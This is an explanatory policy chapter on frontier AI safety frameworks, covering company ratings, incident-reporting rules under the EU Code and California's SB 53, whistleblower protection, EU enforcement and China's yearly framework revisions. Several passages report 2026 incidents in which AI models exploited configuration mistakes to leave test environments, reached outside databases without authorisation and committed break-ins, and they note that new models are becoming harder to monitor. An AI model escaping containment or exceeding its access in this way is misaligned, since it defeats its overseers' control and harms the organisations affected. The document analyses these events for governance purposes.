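Researchers at SaferAI rated the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed all 780 for consistency.

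| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Google DeepMind | Cohere (lowest) | Median of all 12 | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis | 21% | 28% | 18% | 21% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 12% | 7% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 20% | 8% | 18% | 54% |

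The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice on every criterion. If one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 60%, their averages would be 40% and 30%, but the ceiling would be 70%. The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance, so most companies could improve a lot there by copying one another.

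Governance was weakest in what Commitment 8 calls support and assurance. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI did well for its Safety Advisory Group, but its leaders can make decisions without the group. No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. None scored above 10% for finding previously unlisted kinds of risk, which looks like a serious gap after the break-ins of summer 2026.

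The low scores should be interpreted with some caution. SaferAI took its criteria from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, so a company with a sound but different approach would lose marks. Campos also helped with the rating, and SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The researchers scored the commitments in the companies' documents, not whether the companies kept them. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them.

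A later rating by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, covers more than documents. The institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey. The table compares the grades for safety frameworks in the December *AI Safety Index* (2025) with those in the July *AI Safety Index* (2026).

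| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F |

Anthropic's grade rose even though in February the company had dropped its promise to pause. The index recommends that Anthropic reverse this change, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and a fuller framework can get a better grade even if its central promise is weaker. The panel also changed between editions, and its members choose their own weights, so a small difference in a grade may mean little. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud published no framework but still received a D-, largely because of the Chinese rules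 they work under.

Ratings are useful for comparing companies' promises, but checking whether a company keeps them requires access to its internal records. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed rigorous third-party assessment of the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. Unlike SaferAI's raters, an auditor at the Case B developer could compare the raw test results with the published ones and look up who approved the higher threshold.

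### Reporting incidents

Under the EU Code, a company must report a serious incident to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate. The deadline depends on the harm, and starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
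- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company then updates an unresolved report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority (Maginative, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). The report must give the date and nature of the incident and state whether it involved a frontier model, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Officials may share the report with the legislature, the governor and the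 federal government, but the public can't obtain it under the state's records law.

Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, and publishing the details of a break-in could help other attackers. But confidentiality also means that other developers may not learn about a danger in time to check their own systems. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names, which will help researchers more than companies that need a prompt warning about the same fault.

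The break-in at the clinic shows how much the definitions matter. If the Case B developer had signed the Code, it would have five days to report the breach. In California it would have no duty to report, because training the agent took fewer than 10^26 operations. Even above that threshold, the $2 million loss would not trigger a duty. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the duty would depend on the patient's injury and on whether the agent's conduct counted as a loss of control. Most of the 2026 test incidents would probably fall outside that category, because nobody is known to have been hurt in them.

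Both deadlines also start only when the company learns of an incident, so a developer that barely monitors its agents will report incidents late without breaking the deadline. The Code partly deals with this by requiring companies to look for incidents, for example in reports from customers and researchers.

### Protection for whistleblowers

If a company notices an incident and does not report it, regulators depend on its staff to tell them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains how the law extended whistleblower protection. A frontier developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for raising concerns with the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the statute or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic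 risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

The protection covers only employees who work on safety incidents. Suppose an engineer who builds the billing system in Case B learns of the directors' decision to raise the threshold. Even if SB 53 applied to the developer, this part of it wouldn't cover her. California's general employment law protects people who report lawbreaking, but it may not protect her either, because raising a voluntary threshold may be legal.

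The EU's general whistleblower directive, which covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, protects a wider group that includes contractors and job applicants as well as employees. But an engineer dismissed by an American company in San Francisco may get little help from a European court.

A company can also have a good written whistleblowing policy and still pressure people to stay silent. The Future of Life Institute's July reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise a company.

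### Enforcement in Europe

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The Commission used these powers within weeks. It began by asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a spokesperson reminded companies that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By 9 October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

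OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

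Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open a formal investigation that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. After four months of enforcement, there is no public finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

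The Act may not cover what happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the problem of models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so legal experts doubted in October that it covered these incidents, which happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that a break-in could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

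The companies' position would be strongest for a model not yet on the market, such as the Case B agent during training. It would be weaker for a model already on the market when it was tested, because the provider's duty to manage its risks would have begun. If the exemption covers tests on unreleased models, the Commission will have little power over those models at the stage when their developers know least about what they can do.

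The size of the fines is a separate weakness. The maximum is 3% of a company's yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the Case B developer, 3% of $300 million is $9 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. The developer spends that much on research in about three days, while obeying its own threshold could mean nine months without revenue from the agent. A recall would hurt the developer far more than a fine. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter, three civil society groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask the EU to use every step available, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also want officials to verify what companies declare, such as their test results and use of computing power.

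### California's first year

SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The Case B developer spends $2 billion a year on research, or $1 million in under five hours. SaferAI's researchers say it is also still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The attorney general could probably prove that a company missed a promised test date, but would struggle to prove that it failed to take "appropriate" measures.

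Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the statute in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and dated 10 November, a little over a year after the law passed. They describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. They consider it a critical first step, partly because it produces evidence for later rules and has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. They note that risks that were hypothetical when it passed have since been documented, including models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

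They also say California still has to strengthen the network of people able to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two directly affect whether the "verify" half works, because a state office can't check a company's claim about a hacking test without experts who can rerun it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (January 2026) reached a similar conclusion. It compared the statute with ten principles and found only partial or vague agreement.

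Since the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but they show how few people have this expertise and how often regulators and companies will recruit from the same group.

### Keeping the rules current

China has revised its AI Safety Governance Framework every September. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0, released on 9 September 2024, to a declaration. That version sorted risks into the three kinds that later versions kept, and proposed general countermeasures. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, after models had begun to act as agents and small open-source models had made AI easier to obtain. Geopolitechs likens it to an instruction manual, with risk grades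 and more than 30 measures for development, deployment, operation and use, including a way to return to an earlier version of a model.

Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, as agents spread into everyday products and AI made cyberattacks easier to automate. It added the framework for managing agents. TC260 described models that had exploited configuration mistakes to leave a test environment and enter real systems, and it listed as a danger agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. Most earlier lists had left this danger out, but China's national framework included it about two months after OpenAI disclosed its break-in on 21 July.

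The EU could not have moved that fast. The Commission can change thresholds and some lists through delegated acts, but narrowing the exemption for research would take new legislation. Technical standards take even longer, and their absence helped to delay the rules for high-risk systems.

However, China's TC260 can rewrite its framework every year partly because the framework isn't binding. A company that had built its controls around version 2.0 broke no law when version 3.0 appeared. If companies could be fined for not following each edition, they would face new duties every September and might postpone expensive safeguards until they had seen the next one. The standard that would give the five risk grades practical detail is still a draft.

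Elected politicians also have little say in a document that a technical committee writes under the direction of the internet regulator. This matters more for setting the level of risk that the public has to bear than for listing known attacks. A sensible division would put duties, penalties and risk tolerance in legislation, and tests and lists of known dangers in a document that experts update every year. Companies could have six months to adopt each edition, with a faster route for urgent dangers. Legislators would need the right to reject an edition, because a change to a test can alter who has to obey the law.

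Regulators can also learn from supervised trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, before they write general rules. Under the AI Act, a company and a national authority agree on a plan, and the authority supervises the trial and can stop it if serious risks appear. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but must still pay for any damage it causes. When the trial ends, the company receives a report it can use as evidence of compliance. Framework 3.0 also encourages sandboxes, to leave room for mistakes while keeping the risk under control.

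A sandbox would suit Case A well. The agency could run its model in one office for six months while caseworkers also ranked every claim by hand, and the authority would learn what accuracy is achievable before setting a standard for other agencies. For Case B, a trial with ten customers would reveal little about what a million might do with the agent. The trial would also depend on the technical kind of sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and several of those failed in 2026. A regulator that has helped a company through a trial may find it awkward to punish it later, so a different official should handle enforcement.

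### Signs that a framework is failing

An assessor who can't see everything inside a company can still look for warning signs:

- Nobody outside the research and product teams can stop a release. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI rated have no executive risk officer.
- Promises become weaker as models approach the thresholds. The July safety index found this at four leading companies.
- Outside evaluators need the company's permission to publish. None of the 12 companies had ruled out interference.
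- The regulator has to ask again. The AI Office did so after it found the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.
- The list of risks never grows. No company scored above 10% for finding new kinds of risk, whereas TC260 added to its list within weeks of the summer's incidents.

A single sign may have an innocent explanation. For example, a company could weaken a threshold because better evidence showed it was too strict, but it should then be able to produce that evidence.

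### A review schedule for both cases

The agency in Case A can review its model mostly at fixed intervals, while the developer in Case B needs to schedule reviews according to what the agent can do. All the intervals are illustrative.

| When | Case A: ranking welfare claims | Case B: planned general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Complete a rights assessment, using the EU's draft template | Check the isolation of the test environment, the secure storage and the four responsibilities |
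| Routine checks | Count the misplaced claims each month, and compare groups every three months | Test each time training compute doubles and after every later round of training |
| Before wider use | Review the results from the first office | Test before internal use and again before each stage of release |
| After a change or incident | Reassess if the form, the rules or local rents change sharply | Reassess within days of a serious incident, including one at another company |
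| Every year | Consult claimants and welfare advisers, and consider whether to keep the model | Have outside auditors review the framework, and publish any changes with reasons |

The monthly count in Case A is too small to use alone. Suppose the agency adopts the weekly check that catches 30 of the 40 misplaced claims a year, or 2.5 a month on average. If the model's errors doubled, the average would rise to 5. An alarm triggered by 6 or more catches in one month would detect the doubling 38% of the time. An alarm triggered by 13 or more in three months would detect it 73% of the time. Both alarms have about a 4% chance of a false alarm. The agency should therefore act on the three-month total and look at single months only for sudden jumps.

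In Case B, a yearly review alone could miss an entire generation of models. The developer should also treat other companies' incidents as a reason to check its own systems. Anthropic did this after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 and found three break-ins that nobody had noticed. If it had waited for a year-end review, the affected organisations would have remained uninformed for another five months.
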